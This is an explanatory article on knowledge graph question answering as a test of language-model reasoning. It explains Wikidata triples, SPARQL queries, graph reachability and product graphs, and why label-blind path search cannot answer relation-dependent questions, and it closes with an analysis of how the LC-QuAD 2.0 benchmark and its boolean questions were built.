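# Knowledge graph question answering as a test of language-model reasoning, and why graph reachability does not settle it

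## Knowledge graphs, questions over them, and graph search

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. One link might record that Lyon is in France, and another that Marie Curie worked in chemistry. Knowledge graph question answering (KGQA) is the task of using these facts to answer questions written in ordinary language. To answer "Which field did Marie Curie work in?", a system has to find the link from Marie Curie to chemistry. Researchers also use the task to test whether language models can reason. It suits this purpose because people can inspect the facts, a program can compute the correct answer, and a question can require one fact or a combination of several.

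*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its current use to 2012, when Google announced a product of that name. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others followed. The definition is still disputed, and the paper deliberately uses a broad one, a graph of data about the real world whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Question answering needs only a narrower definition, a set of three-part facts, each linking two entities by a named relation.

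Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit, is the best-known open knowledge graph. It held about 43 million statements in August 2014, less than two years after its launch (Vrandečić and Krötzsch, 2014, *Wikidata*), and more than 1.6 billion by January 2025 (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026, *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*).

### Four facts about Marie Curie

In Wikidata's format, with names in place of the site's internal numbers, four facts about Marie Curie look like this:

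```
(Marie Curie, field of work, chemistry)
(Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)
(Marie Curie, date of birth, 7 November 1867)
(Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) [point in time: 1911]
```

*Wikidata in brief* (Lih, 2018), a one-page guide to the site, uses the first and last of these as examples. The Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* gives the same date and place of birth.

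Each line contains a triple, which is one fact in the form (subject, relation, object). Marie Curie, chemistry, Warsaw and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry are entities, which are things that can have facts of their own. The relation is the named link between the subject and the object. Wikidata's term for it is "property", and other writers use "predicate". Wikidata gives every entity a Q-number and every relation a P-number, so the first triple is stored as (Q7186, P101, Q2329). These identifiers separate the facts about entities that share a name. For example, Hanley (2026), in a lesson on Wikidata for historians, points to two Egyptians named Gamal Abdel Nasser, one the president (Q39524) and the other an actor (Q12205892).

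The date in the third line is a literal, which is an object that is a value rather than an entity. Numbers and text strings are also literals. Each relation in Wikidata takes a fixed type of object. In Vrandečić and Krötzsch's examples, "population" takes a number, "postal code" takes a string, and "has father" takes another entity. A literal cannot be the subject of a triple, so a chain of triples cannot continue past it.

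The bracket at the end of the fourth line, in a notation that Falquet and Aljalbout use, is a qualifier, which is extra information attached to a fact. Here, the year 1911 describes the award of the prize to Marie Curie. Vrandečić and Krötzsch explain why qualifiers are useful with the population of Rome, which Wikipedia gave as 2,651,040 as of 2010, based on estimates. A bare triple has no room for the year or the method. Editors could have invented a relation "estimated population in 2010" or a separate entity "Rome in 2010", but either would be clumsy. Qualifiers can also add a third participant. For example, Meryl Streep is a cast member of the film *The Iron Lady*, and a qualifier adds that her role was Margaret Thatcher.

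Some qualifiers only add detail, but others limit where or when a fact holds, and those are easy to lose. Falquet and Aljalbout give the example of a German web address that is IBM's official website only for Germany. They also cite the marriage of George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst, which lasted from 1960 to 1965. Without the dates, the triple (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) doesn't show that the marriage ended. About 20% of all Wikidata statements had at least one qualifier in January 2025. Copying triples into a test without their qualifiers probably changes what some of the facts mean.

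### Two kinds of query

Programs put questions to a knowledge graph in SPARQL, a query language whose current form dates from W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), a specification from the body that sets standards for the web. The core of a SPARQL query is a triple with a gap in it. A word with a question mark in front, such as `?field`, is a variable and marks the gap, and the query engine looks for everything in the graph that fits. The SELECT form returns whatever it finds:

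```
SELECT ?field
WHERE { wd:Q7186 wdt:P101 ?field . }
```

The query means "List everything that the graph records as a field of work of Marie Curie," and its answers include chemistry (Q2329). The prefixes `wd:` and `wdt:` abbreviate long web addresses for entities and relations respectively, as the Wikidata Query Service tutorial's *Basic SPARQL query* explains. The `wdt:` prefix also affects the answer. Wikidata's editors can mark one of several competing values as preferred, and according to guidance from State Library Victoria (2025), `wdt:` returns only preferred values where they exist, and ordinary ones otherwise.

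The ASK form returns true or false:

```
ASK { wd:Q7186 wdt:P101 wd:Q2329 . }
```

Read aloud: "Does the graph record chemistry as a field of work of Marie Curie?" This pattern has no gap, and the answer is true. An ASK query can have gaps as well, with conditions on what may fill them:

```
ASK {
  wd:Q7186 wdt:P569 ?born .
  FILTER (?born < "1900-01-01"^^xsd:dateTime)
}
```

In English, the query is "Does Marie Curie have a date of birth before 1 January 1900?" The first line inside the braces fetches the date, and the FILTER line removes any date that fails the comparison. She was born in 1867, so the answer is again true.

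ASK returns false whenever the pattern has no match in the data, so a false answer may only mean that the graph lacks the fact. In one of W3C's examples, the graph holds Alice's name and homepage but no email address for her. A query for someone named Alice with a particular email address returns false, although Alice may well use that address. Wikidata lets editors record a definite absence, such as that Australia shares a border with no country. Most gaps in the graph are ordinary incompleteness, though, and ASK returns false in both cases.

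The choice of relation can change an answer just as much. Hanley searched Wikidata for everything whose "movement" (P135) is progressivism and got only a couple of results. The same search with "political ideology" (P1142) returned hundreds. Either relation is a fair reading of the English question "Who or what is progressive?"

### From a query to a test question

In *LC-QuAD 2.0*, Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues describe KGQA mostly as translating an English question into a formal query, which then retrieves the answer. They call a question simple if it needs one triple and complex if it needs more.

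A language model can answer a question without translating it into a formal query. The tester puts a subgraph, the small part of the knowledge graph that bears on the question, into the prompt, and the model writes its answer directly. Marking still requires a formal query, called the gold query, which defines the correct answer to a benchmark question. For a boolean question, whose answer is true or false, the gold query is an ASK query. LC-QuAD 2.0, a benchmark of 30,000 questions by Dubey and colleagues, includes boolean questions such as "Did Breaking Bad have 5 seasons?"

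### Paths and reachability

A directed graph has a set of nodes *V* and a set of edges *E*, where each edge is an ordered pair (*u*, *v*) that leads from node *u* to node *v*. As *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) defines the term, one can follow an edge only from its start to its end. A path of *k* steps, or hops, is a sequence of nodes *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ in which every pair (*v*ᵢ₋₁, *v*ᵢ) is an edge. Node *v* is reachable from node *u* if at least one path leads from *u* to *v*. Reachability is a yes-or-no property of two nodes, and it does not specify which path connects them or how many paths there are.

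A knowledge graph is a directed graph in which each triple is an arrow from subject to object, labelled with the relation. One hop from Marie Curie, along the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), leads to Warsaw, and a second, along (Warsaw, country, Poland), leads to Poland. Neither arrow leads back. In an unlabelled graph, the "place of birth" and "country" arrows look the same.

### Breadth-first search by hand

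The standard ways of deciding reachability are simple enough to carry out on paper. Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, a study from IBM Research that trained a small language model on graph problems, print an unlabelled graph with five nodes, 0 to 4, and these edges:

```
0 → 1, 2
1 → 3
2 → 1, 4
4 → 0
```

Node 3 has no outgoing edges. Is node 4 reachable from node 0?

Breadth-first search keeps a queue of nodes it has discovered but not yet examined, and a record of every node it has seen. At each step it takes the node at the front of the queue, follows its outgoing edges and adds any unseen nodes to the back. It stops with "yes" when it finds the target and with "no" if the queue empties first.

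| Step | Node taken from the front | Where its edges lead | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | [0] |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 2, both new | [1, 2] |
| 2 | 1 | 3, new | [2, 3] |
| 3 | 2 | 1, already seen; 4, the target | search ends: yes |

The path is 0 → 2 → 4, two hops long. No shorter path exists, because the search reaches every node one hop away before any node two hops away.

In the same graph, node 4 is not reachable from node 1. A search from node 1 takes the queue from [1] to [3] to [], since node 3 has no outgoing edges, and ends without finding node 4. Node 1 is reachable from node 4, however, by way of node 0. The search can return "yes" as soon as it finds the target, but it must visit every node reachable from the start before it can return "no". Recording seen nodes also matters here, because without that record a search for an unreachable target might never end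 on a graph with a loop, such as 0 → 2 → 4 → 0.

Depth-first search instead follows one chain of edges as far as it goes and backs up only at a dead end. From node 0, it would visit 1 and then 3, return to 0, and reach 4 through 2. The two methods always give the same answer about whether a path exists.

### How a model learns such a procedure

A programmer can produce an unlimited number of problems like this one by generating random graphs, picking two nodes in each, running the search and storing the result. These are synthetic graph tasks, meaning that a program generates the problem and an algorithm answers it. Shirai and colleagues name their nodes with random dictionary words, so a model can gain little from knowing what the words mean. In the graph above, node 2 is "eulogy" and node 3 is "benzoiodohydrin".

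Four terms come up constantly in work on training models for these tasks.

- **Chain of thought** is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In Shirai and colleagues' training examples it is the search itself, queue included, which a program writes out from a template; at test time they mark only the final answer.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on example questions with the desired responses. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers with which it computes, so that those responses become more likely.
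- **LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. In place of a new version of a weight matrix *W*, it learns two thin matrices *B* and *A* and uses *W* + *BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and additions of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers and not 16.8 million.
- **Reinforcement learning with checkable answers** needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

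Suppose one of these methods works, and a model reliably finds a path from node 0 to node 4. Any benefit for questions about Marie Curie would be transfer, a gain on one kind of task caused by training on another. The gain would have to carry over from unnamed arrows to facts, where the meaning of the entities and relations also matters, as Shirai and colleagues point out.

A high KGQA score also does not necessarily show that a model reasons. The model may have known the answers before it saw any triples. A tester can check this by comparing the score with a no-graph baseline, which is the same model's score on the same questions with no facts in the prompt. Another possibility is that most of the questions have the same answer. In that case the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, is already high. Whether a model that can find paths can also answer questions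 over a knowledge graph is a separate question.

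## Why a path between two entities does not answer the question

Take four facts about an invented person:

```
(Ada, born in, Lyon)
(Lyon, country, France)
(Ada, works in, Berlin)
(Berlin, country, Germany)
```

A search from Ada reaches two countries, France and Germany, in two hops each, but only France answers "In which country was Ada born?" Only the relation on the first hop distinguishes the right path from the wrong one.

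Angles, Arenas and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Foundations of Modern Query Languages for Graph Databases* with the film *Unforgiven*, which Clint Eastwood both acted in and directed. The graph therefore has two arrows between the same two nodes, and without labels nobody can tell which one stands for directing. Angles and colleagues call reachability regardless of labels "path existence", and add that in practice people often need conditions on the labels too.

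### Swapping two labels

Now exchange the labels "born in" and "works in":

```
(Ada, works in, Lyon)
(Lyon, country, France)
(Ada, born in, Berlin)
(Berlin, country, Germany)
```

Every arrow still joins the same two nodes, so the unlabelled graph is unchanged. But the answer to "Was Ada born in Lyon?" has changed from yes to no.

Let *G* be the original graph, *G*′ the swapped one, and *U*(*G*) the graph *G* with every relation name deleted. The swap moves no arrows, so *U*(*G*) = *U*(*G*′). A method that ignores relation names computes its answer *f*(*q*, *U*(*G*)) from only the question *q* and the unlabelled graph, so it gives the same answer for both graphs. The correct answers are opposite, so the method gets exactly one of the two right and scores 50% over any number of such pairs.

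A better search algorithm can't raise that score. Random guessing averages the same score, since a method that answers "true" with probability *p* gets an average of *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 question right per pair. The entities' names and anything a model has memorized about them don't help either, because these are the same for both questions in a pair.

A method that ignores relation labels can score well above 50% on an ordinary test. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) asked language models whether a given triple was in a graph. Half of the triples were real. The other half were real triples with the subject, relation or object replaced so that the result was not in the graph. A method that answers "true" whenever any arrow leads from the subject to the object would get every real triple right. It would also get most of the false ones right when the subject or object was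 replaced, because two entities paired this way rarely have an arrow between them. It would consistently fail only when the relation was replaced. If the three kinds of replacement were equally common, the method would score about 83%. Testing whether a model reads relations therefore requires false questions that differ from true ones only in the relation, and label-swapped pairs are the cleanest version of these.

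### What questions ask for beyond a path

A slightly larger graph is enough to illustrate the other things a question can require:

```
(Ada, born in, Lyon)         (Ada, works in, Berlin)
(Ben, born in, Lyon)         (Ben, works in, Lyon)
(Cleo, born in, Berlin)      (Cleo, works in, Berlin)
(Ben, teacher, Eva)          (Cleo, teacher, Eva)
(Lyon, country, France)      (Berlin, country, Germany)
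(Ada, year of birth, 1980)   (Ben, year of birth, 1962)
```

In the queries below, a colon marks the names that come from this graph. The birthplace question is a chain of two triples:

```
SELECT ?c WHERE { :Ada :born_in ?city . ?city :country ?c . }
```

The answer is France. With `:works_in` in place of `:born_in`, it would be Germany.

Direction matters as much as the relation. "Whom did Eva teach?" becomes:

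```
SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x :teacher :Eva . }
```

The answers are Ben and Cleo. Both "teacher" arrows point at Eva and none leads away from her, so a directed search that starts from Eva reaches nobody. Ignoring direction doesn't solve this, because "Did Eva teach Ben?" and "Did Ben teach Eva?" would then get the same answer.

Some questions put two conditions on the same unknown person, such as "Who was born in Lyon and works in Berlin?"

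```
SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x :born_in :Lyon . ?x :works_in :Berlin . }
```

Ada and Ben were born in Lyon, and Ada and Cleo work in Berlin. Only Ada is in both groups.

"Is Ada younger than Ben?" needs a comparison of two numbers:

```
ASK {
  :Ada :year_of_birth ?a .
  :Ben :year_of_birth ?b .
  FILTER (?a > ?b)
}
```

The answer is true because 1980 is later than 1962. A search can fetch both years, but the arrows don't show which is later.

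Counting is another operation on what a search finds. For "How many people in the graph were born in Lyon?", the query is:

```
SELECT (COUNT(?x) AS ?n) WHERE { ?x :born_in :Lyon . }
```

The answer is 2. Three triples have Lyon as their object, so a count that ignored the relation would come to 3.

Markowitz and colleagues asked seven models counting questions of this kind, including some that required a second hop, and most of the models scored between 40% and 60%. Of the five tasks in the study, checking whether a single triple was present was the easiest and finding a shortest path was the hardest. One model scored 47% on the shortest-path task, and no other scored above 17%. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the tasks suggests that reading facts and finding paths are separate skills. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because a shortest-path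 answer had to match exactly.

A question can also turn on a fact that is missing. "Who was born in Lyon but does not work there?" becomes:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x :born_in :Lyon .
  MINUS { ?x :works_in :Lyon . }
}
```

MINUS removes everyone who matches the second pattern, so the query returns Ada but not Ben. If Ada had a second job in Lyon that nobody had recorded, the query would still return her.

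Earlier language models struggled with questions containing a "not." *CLR-Fact* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on such questions without giving them the graph, and all eight did worst on negation in both general knowledge and biomedicine. On general knowledge, GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 25.0% on negation, against 38.4% on questions that ended by following a relation. The score is the number of correct entries among the first ten answers, divided by ten, so a question with only three correct answers can't score above 30%. Some of the difference between question types may therefore reflect how many answers each type has.

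Qualifiers are the last item. Suppose that Ada started her job in Berlin in 2015, and the question is "Did Ada work in Berlin in 2010?" The bare triple (Ada, works in, Berlin) suggests that she did. Angles and colleagues describe a standard way to store the date in ordinary triples, which is to make the job a node of its own:

```
(Ada, job, job1)   (job1, place, Berlin)   (job1, start, 2015)
```

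The query can then test the date:

```
ASK {
  :Ada :job ?j .
  ?j :place :Berlin .
  ?j :start ?s .
  FILTER (?s <= 2010)
}
```

The query returns false, although a path still leads from Ada to Berlin. That path used to be one hop long and is now two, so the number of hops in a question depends partly on how the graph stores its facts. LC-QuAD 2.0 has question types for counts and qualifiers, among others.

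### From the wording of a question to a relation name

All of these queries name their relations, but a question like "Where does Ada come from?" does not. Someone or something has to decide whether "come from" means "born in" before any search can start. In Hanley's search for progressivism, the choice of relation determined whether the search returned a couple of results or hundreds.

*Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Freebase, an older knowledge graph. The question is "What language did Jewish people speak?" The entity "Jewish people" has 5,308 links to its immediate neighbours. Of these, 5,149 lead to individual Jewish people through the relation `people.ethnicity.people`, and only 25 use the relation `people.ethnicity.languages_spoken`. Many retrieval systems keep relations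 whose names resemble the wording of the question. The word "people" appears in the question and in both relation names, so such a system may keep the 5,149 irrelevant links along with the 25 useful ones. Each irrelevant neighbour then brings in links of its own at the next hop.

In Yuan and colleagues' system, a language model proposes what to look for next, and the program compares that proposal with the names in the graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions over Freebase, the system's top answer was correct 78.88% of the time, about seven percentage points above the result for an earlier system that matched the question's wording directly. The new system also explores the graph differently, so the better choice of relations may explain only part of the gain.

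Answering a one-hop question consists almost entirely of choosing the entity and the relation. After that, the model only has to do a single lookup, so flawless graph search gives it no advantage.

### When a chain of relations becomes reachability again

A good objection to the label-swap argument comes from database theory. If a question follows a known chain of relations, one can build a new graph in which plain reachability gives the right answer.

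The chain for "In which country was Ada born?" is "born in" followed by "country". A regular path query finds nodes joined by a path whose labels match such a pattern. The pattern can also contain alternatives and repetition. For example, Angles and colleagues write knows⁺ for one or more "knows" links in a row, which covers friends, friends of friends and so on.

An automaton is a simple machine that reads labels one at a time and moves between numbered states. The one for Ada's question has three:

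```
state 0 --born in--> state 1 --country--> state 2 (accept)
```

The next step combines the automaton with the knowledge graph to form a product graph, in which each node is a pair of an entity and a state. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Regular Path Queries* (Casel and Schmid, 2021) defines an edge from (*u*, *p*) to (*v*, *p*′) if, for some label *a*, the knowledge graph has an edge from *u* to *v* labelled *a* and the automaton moves from *p* to *p*′ on reading *a*.

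The four original triples contain five entities, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. Only three edges satisfy the rule:

```
(Ada, 0)    → (Lyon, 1)       from "born in"
(Lyon, 1)   → (France, 2)     from "country"
(Berlin, 1) → (Germany, 2)    from "country"
```

A breadth-first search from (Ada, 0) goes to (Lyon, 1) and then to (France, 2), where it stops because state 2 accepts. It never reaches (Germany, 2), because the only edge into that node comes from (Berlin, 1), and no edge leads to (Berlin, 1) since the automaton has no move for "works in". The search doesn't read labels, because they were already used to determine which edges exist.

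After the label swap, the edge from (Ada, 0) leads to (Berlin, 1) instead of (Lyon, 1), and the same search ends at Germany. This is consistent with the 50% result, because building the product graph requires reading the labels.

The method is efficient and general. Casel and Schmid report that it answers a yes-or-no question in time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the size of the pattern, and they find evidence that no algorithm can do much better. They suggest that programming it would be a suitable exercise for a first-year course. *Towards Query Optimization for SPARQL Property Paths* (2015) traces the idea back to G+, an early graph query language. *PathFinder* (2023) describes a system that builds only the parts of the product graph that a query needs. To handle questions that follow edges backwards, one can first add a reversed copy of every edge, with its own label.

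So for this family of questions, graph search is enough once the product graph exists. A language model given a question and a list of triples has no product graph. It has to work out the chain of relations from the wording, then discard the edges that don't fit at each step. Practice on ready-made unlabelled graphs, such as those Shirai and colleagues used to train their model, covers only the search that comes afterwards. For "born in" followed by "country", that search is just two lookups, which hardly need a queue or a record of visited nodes. Skill at search matters more when a relation can repeat any number of times, as in "Is this person a descendant of that one?" If training on reachability helps with KGQA at all, it probably helps with questions like that.

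Several of the needs from the previous examples fall outside the reply altogether, or need something extra:

| What the question needs | Can a search of the product graph answer it? |
|---|---|
| A certain relation, or a chain of them | Yes, after someone has chosen the relations |
| A certain direction | Yes, with reversed edges added |
| Two conditions on one unknown person | Yes, for "Is there anyone born in Lyon who works in Berlin?": go backwards along "born in" from Lyon, then forwards along "works in" to Berlin |
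| Three conditions on one unknown person | No |
| A comparison of numbers | No; the search finds the numbers, but a further step must compare them |
| A count | No; a further step must count the distinct end points |
| Absence of a fact | Yes, if the question is whether a path is missing; removing one set of answers from another takes a further step |
| A qualifier such as a date | No; the date hangs off the path on a side branch and needs a comparison |

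The row on three conditions is the least obvious. An example is the question "Is there anyone who was born in Lyon, had Eva as a teacher and works in Berlin?"

```
ASK { ?x :born_in :Lyon . ?x :teacher :Eva . ?x :works_in :Berlin . }
```

The answer is false. Ada has no recorded teacher, Ben works in Lyon, and Cleo was born in Berlin. Yet a single walk can appear to satisfy all three conditions. It goes from Lyon back to Ben, on to his teacher Eva, back to her other student Cleo, and on to Berlin. The walk switches from Ben to Cleo partway through. The automaton's state determines which label may come next but does not record which person the walk visited earlier.

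Richer query languages fix some of this. In one that Angles and colleagues describe, a path can include a test for a side branch at each node, which the three-condition question requires. Another can compare values at the two ends of a step. Plain reachability includes neither test. For combinations of several path conditions, the survey gives a two-stage procedure. The first stage, where reachability is useful, evaluates each path condition separately and adds its results to the graph as new edges. The second matches the whole pattern against the enlarged graph, which is a different problem from reachability.

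### How hard the problems are in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. The relevant classes here are L, NL, P, NP and PSPACE, each of which contains the one before it.

*Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) proves that reachability in a directed graph is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. For reachability, the machine stores only the current node and a step counter, guesses the next node at each step, and accepts if it arrives at the target. Its memory grows only with the logarithm of the size of the graph. "Complete" means that every other problem in NL can be converted into a reachability problem. *Logspace reduction of directed reachability for bounded genus graphs* (Kyncl and Vyskocil, 2009) describes reachability as a standard complete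 problem for the class.

A conjunctive query is a set of triple patterns joined by "and", and its answer can leave out some of the variables. Angles and colleagues report that evaluating one is NP-complete if both the query and the graph count as input. Map colouring illustrates why. Suppose a graph has six triples, stating that red, green and blue each differ from the other two. A query can have one variable for every country on a map and one pattern, such as `?france :differs_from ?germany`, for every shared border. The query has a match only if three colours are enough for the map. The graph has the same six triples for every map, so all of the difficulty comes from the query.

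In *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL*, Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez (2006) studied the problem of checking whether a proposed assignment of values to variables is an answer to a query. They worked out how much each of the language's main operators adds to the complexity of that problem.

- With only "and" and simple filters, the check takes time proportional to the size of the query multiplied by the size of the data. The values are already there, so the program just looks up each triple.
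- Adding UNION, which accepts a match to either of two patterns, makes the problem NP-complete.
- Adding OPTIONAL, which keeps an answer even when some extra part of it has no match, makes the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE covers everything that a machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

The result for "and" is consistent with the NP-completeness of conjunctive queries, because a conjunctive query may leave some variables out of its answer, and the program has to find values for them. Pérez and colleagues studied only a core of SPARQL, but Angles and colleagues report that evaluation stays PSPACE-complete when path expressions are added under the current standard's rules.

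These results do not show that a KGQA question with one or two hops is harder than reachability, because they describe the worst case as queries grow. A question about Ada's birthplace has two triple patterns however large the graph becomes. Pérez and colleagues show that when the query is fixed and only the data grows, the problem is in L for every pattern in their core language. L is contained in NL, so by this measure a fixed question is no harder than reachability. The graphs are also small. In a subgraph of 200 triples, the size that Markowitz and colleagues used, a program could check a two-hop question by trying all 40,000 ordered pairs of triples. Such questions differ from reachability because their answers depend on labels, and a method that ignores labels cannot recover them through more computation. Complexity classes also do not predict how often a language model will make mistakes.

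Labels make the search itself harder in at least one case, when a path may not visit any node twice. In an unlabelled graph, this rule does not affect whether a path exists, because cutting the loops out of a path leaves a path between the same two nodes. But when the labels must match a pattern, cutting out a loop can break the match. Finding a matching path without repeated nodes can then be NP-complete even for a fixed pattern, according to Angles and colleagues.

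### Counting the steps that a benchmark really needs

The number of hops in a query can also overstate how much reasoning the answer took. The clearest evidence comes from complex query answering, a neighbouring field in which researchers hide some of a graph's triples, train a model on the rest and ask it formal queries whose answers depend on the hidden ones. The simplest such task is link prediction, in which the model predicts one missing triple.

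*Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines the two most widely used benchmarks, FB15k237 and NELL995. One example query asks for an actor from a film that was shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray. The query involves three facts, but the number the model has to predict depends on the answer. For Kirsten Dunst, who was in *Spider-Man 2*, two of the facts were in the training data, so the model had to predict only one. For Andy Serkis, who was in *King Kong*, all three were hidden.

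Most answers are of the easy kind. In FB15k237, 98.1% of the answers to two-hop queries needed only one hidden triple, and 1.9% needed two. For three-hop queries, 97.2% needed one and 0.1% needed all three. The results for NELL995 were similar, except for one query type where 49.5% of answers needed only one.

Researchers build these benchmarks by hiding a random minority of triples, which explains most of this. If they hide one triple in ten, a two-hop path is missing at least one triple with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and both with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so only about 5% of the incomplete paths are missing both. An answer reachable by several paths is easier still, since one path with a single gap is enough. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024) also criticises existing benchmarks for their mostly simple queries and many easy answers.

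Gregucci and colleagues found that leading models performed much worse on queries that needed several predictions. They built harder benchmarks with a more even mix. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) reports that the two-hop queries in these benchmarks have 10,000 answers that need one prediction and 10,000 that need two.

*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) then compared five trained methods with an untrained one on the harder benchmarks. To find which country Aaron Judge's baseball team is in, the untrained method drops Aaron Judge from the query, follows "plays baseball for" and "located in" from every player in the graph, and ranks the countries by the number of paths that reach them. Each method's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, as a percentage. On three-hop chains in the harder version of FB15k237, the path-counting method scored 3.9% and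 the best trained method scored 4.0%.

Brunink and colleagues' conclusion that no trained method consistently beats counting is literally true, but one of the five, QTO, did better than counting in 20 of their 21 comparisons. The trained methods were often far ahead on queries that combine several conditions, and the scores were close mainly on chains. Even so, a method that had discarded the subject of the question came close to the best score on chains, which suggests that much of that score reflects which answers are common in general.

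The percentages from these benchmarks don't apply to a test that puts every necessary triple into the prompt, because there are no missing triples to predict. But a question can still take fewer steps to answer than its query has hops. If the prompt for "In which country was Ada born?" contains Lyon and France but leaves out Berlin and Germany, a model can answer this two-hop question correctly by picking France, the only country in the prompt, without following a path or reading a relation.

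## How LC-QuAD 2.0 was built and how far its labels can be trusted

A question paired with a two-hop query may not take two steps to answer, so it matters how a benchmark's questions were written. For LC-QuAD 2.0, a program first generated queries from Wikidata, and paid workers, who did not need to know SPARQL, then turned them into English questions. Every question therefore has a gold query, but the two do not always have the same meaning.

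### From an entity to an English question

Dubey and colleagues took their entities from Wikipedia's Vital Articles, a list of important topics, and looked up the matching entries in Wikidata. They avoided choosing entities by popularity because that would have given them too many from a few classes, such as people.

Next they wrote 22 query templates, which are queries with blanks for the entities and relations. Each type of question had its own list of allowed relations. The list for counting questions, for example, left out "place of birth", since a person has only one. A program combined an entity, a template and an allowed relation, fetched the relevant facts from the graph and filled in the blanks. Fixed rules then converted the query into a clumsy template question.

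The rest was crowd work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers first rewrote each template question in natural English. In a second round, workers paraphrased the result, using synonyms and different grammar. In the third round, workers compared the template question with the rewritten one, and the rewritten one with the paraphrase, and marked whether each pair meant the same. Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation*, show one item at every stage:

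```
Query:              select distinct ?answer where { wd:Q37187 wdt:P2645 ?answer }
Template question:  What is {mean lifetime} of {red blood cell}?
First wording:      Which is the mean lifetime for red blood cell?
Paraphrase:         What is a red blood cell's mean lifetime?
```

None of the three rounds included a comparison with the query itself or a check of the answer. Dubey and colleagues automatically measured how similar the versions were in meaning, and the averages were between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. These scores are weak evidence of quality, because two sentences can score as very similar even if one has the wrong name.

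The published benchmark has 30,000 questions, 21,258 entities and 1,310 relations. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Chinese Multi-type Complex Questions Answering Dataset over Wikidata*, later counted 30,226 questions and 3,660 relations. Their relation count may be higher because the same relation can appear in several forms in SPARQL, such as `p:P39` and `ps:P39`.

The questions fall into ten types. Some ask for a single fact, a single fact whose answer must be of a given kind, or an answer that requires two connected facts. Others use qualifiers, involve dates, or make two requests in one sentence. The rest ask for a count, for the largest or smallest of something, or for names that contain a certain word or letter, or they ask whether a statement is true.

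### The boolean questions

Dubey and colleagues used facts that match the graph for true boolean questions and generated false facts for false ones. They do not report what share of the boolean questions is false, which determines the majority baseline, or how they generated the false facts, which determines whether a model has to read the relation to spot one. Finding out requires looking at the questions.

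The simplest ASK template contains one complete triple. Zou and colleagues give the query for "Was Stevie Nicks a musical composer?":

```
ASK WHERE { wd:Q234691 wdt:P101 wd:Q207628 }
```

P101 is "field of work", so the query checks for the triple (Stevie Nicks, field of work, musical composition).

Dubey and colleagues also chose relations whose object is a number, so that the benchmark would include boolean questions about numbers. "Did Breaking Bad have 5 seasons?" can take this form, with names in place of Wikidata's identifiers:

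```
ASK { :Breaking_Bad :number_of_seasons ?n . FILTER (?n = 5) }
```

Numbers are convenient because a program can produce a question whose answer is false by changing, say, 5 to 6, without finding another entity. Answering the question takes one lookup and one comparison.

The test set gives a rough idea of how many boolean questions LC-QuAD 2.0 has. Shirai and colleagues took all the boolean questions in it, kept those whose gold query still gave a valid answer, and tested models on the remaining 475. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2022) reports that the test set has 6,046 questions, so at least about 8% of them were boolean. At that rate, the whole benchmark would have about 2,400. However, the copy of Dubey and colleagues' data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face has only 4,781 test questions. If the 475 came from that copy, the share was about 10% and the total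 is closer to 3,000. *Template-based Question Answering using Recursive Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar share for the older LC-QuAD 1.0, where 9.57% of the 5,000 questions were boolean and each of those had exactly one triple.

Searching the files for gold queries that start with ASK gives an exact count of the yes/no questions. This is safer than relying on the files' type information, which Ferguson and colleagues found does not match the ten published types, so they had to sort the questions by hand.

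### A test of writing queries

Dubey and colleagues built LC-QuAD 2.0 for systems that translate questions into SPARQL. Scores on that task measure something different from scores on reading facts in a prompt, and the boolean questions show how large the difference can be.

*SAGA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model looks things up in the graph to help it write the query. On the 90 boolean questions in its LC-QuAD 2.0 test set, the system answered 50 correctly (55.6%), and an earlier system, SPINACH, answered 23 correctly (25.6%). Random guessing would get about 45 right.

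A system can score below chance on true-or-false questions because it may write the wrong kind of query. If it writes SELECT instead of ASK, it gets back a list of entities or nothing, and both are wrong. The new system predicts the type of answer needed before it looks anything up, and *SAGA* credits most of the gain to this step. When a prompt asks for "true" or "false" directly, a system can't make this mistake. A 60% score would then be poor, although it would beat both systems here.

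Researchers testing something other than query writing have often left out the boolean questions. The experiments in *UNIQORN* (2021), a system that answers from both graphs and text, excluded them along with counting questions. *GraphextQA* (2023), a benchmark that pairs each question with a subgraph, also excluded them, because when the answer is false, the triple in the query does not exist and there is no subgraph to retrieve. If only the true questions had been kept, the answer would always have been "yes". Any test that puts a subgraph in the prompt has the same problem with these questions.

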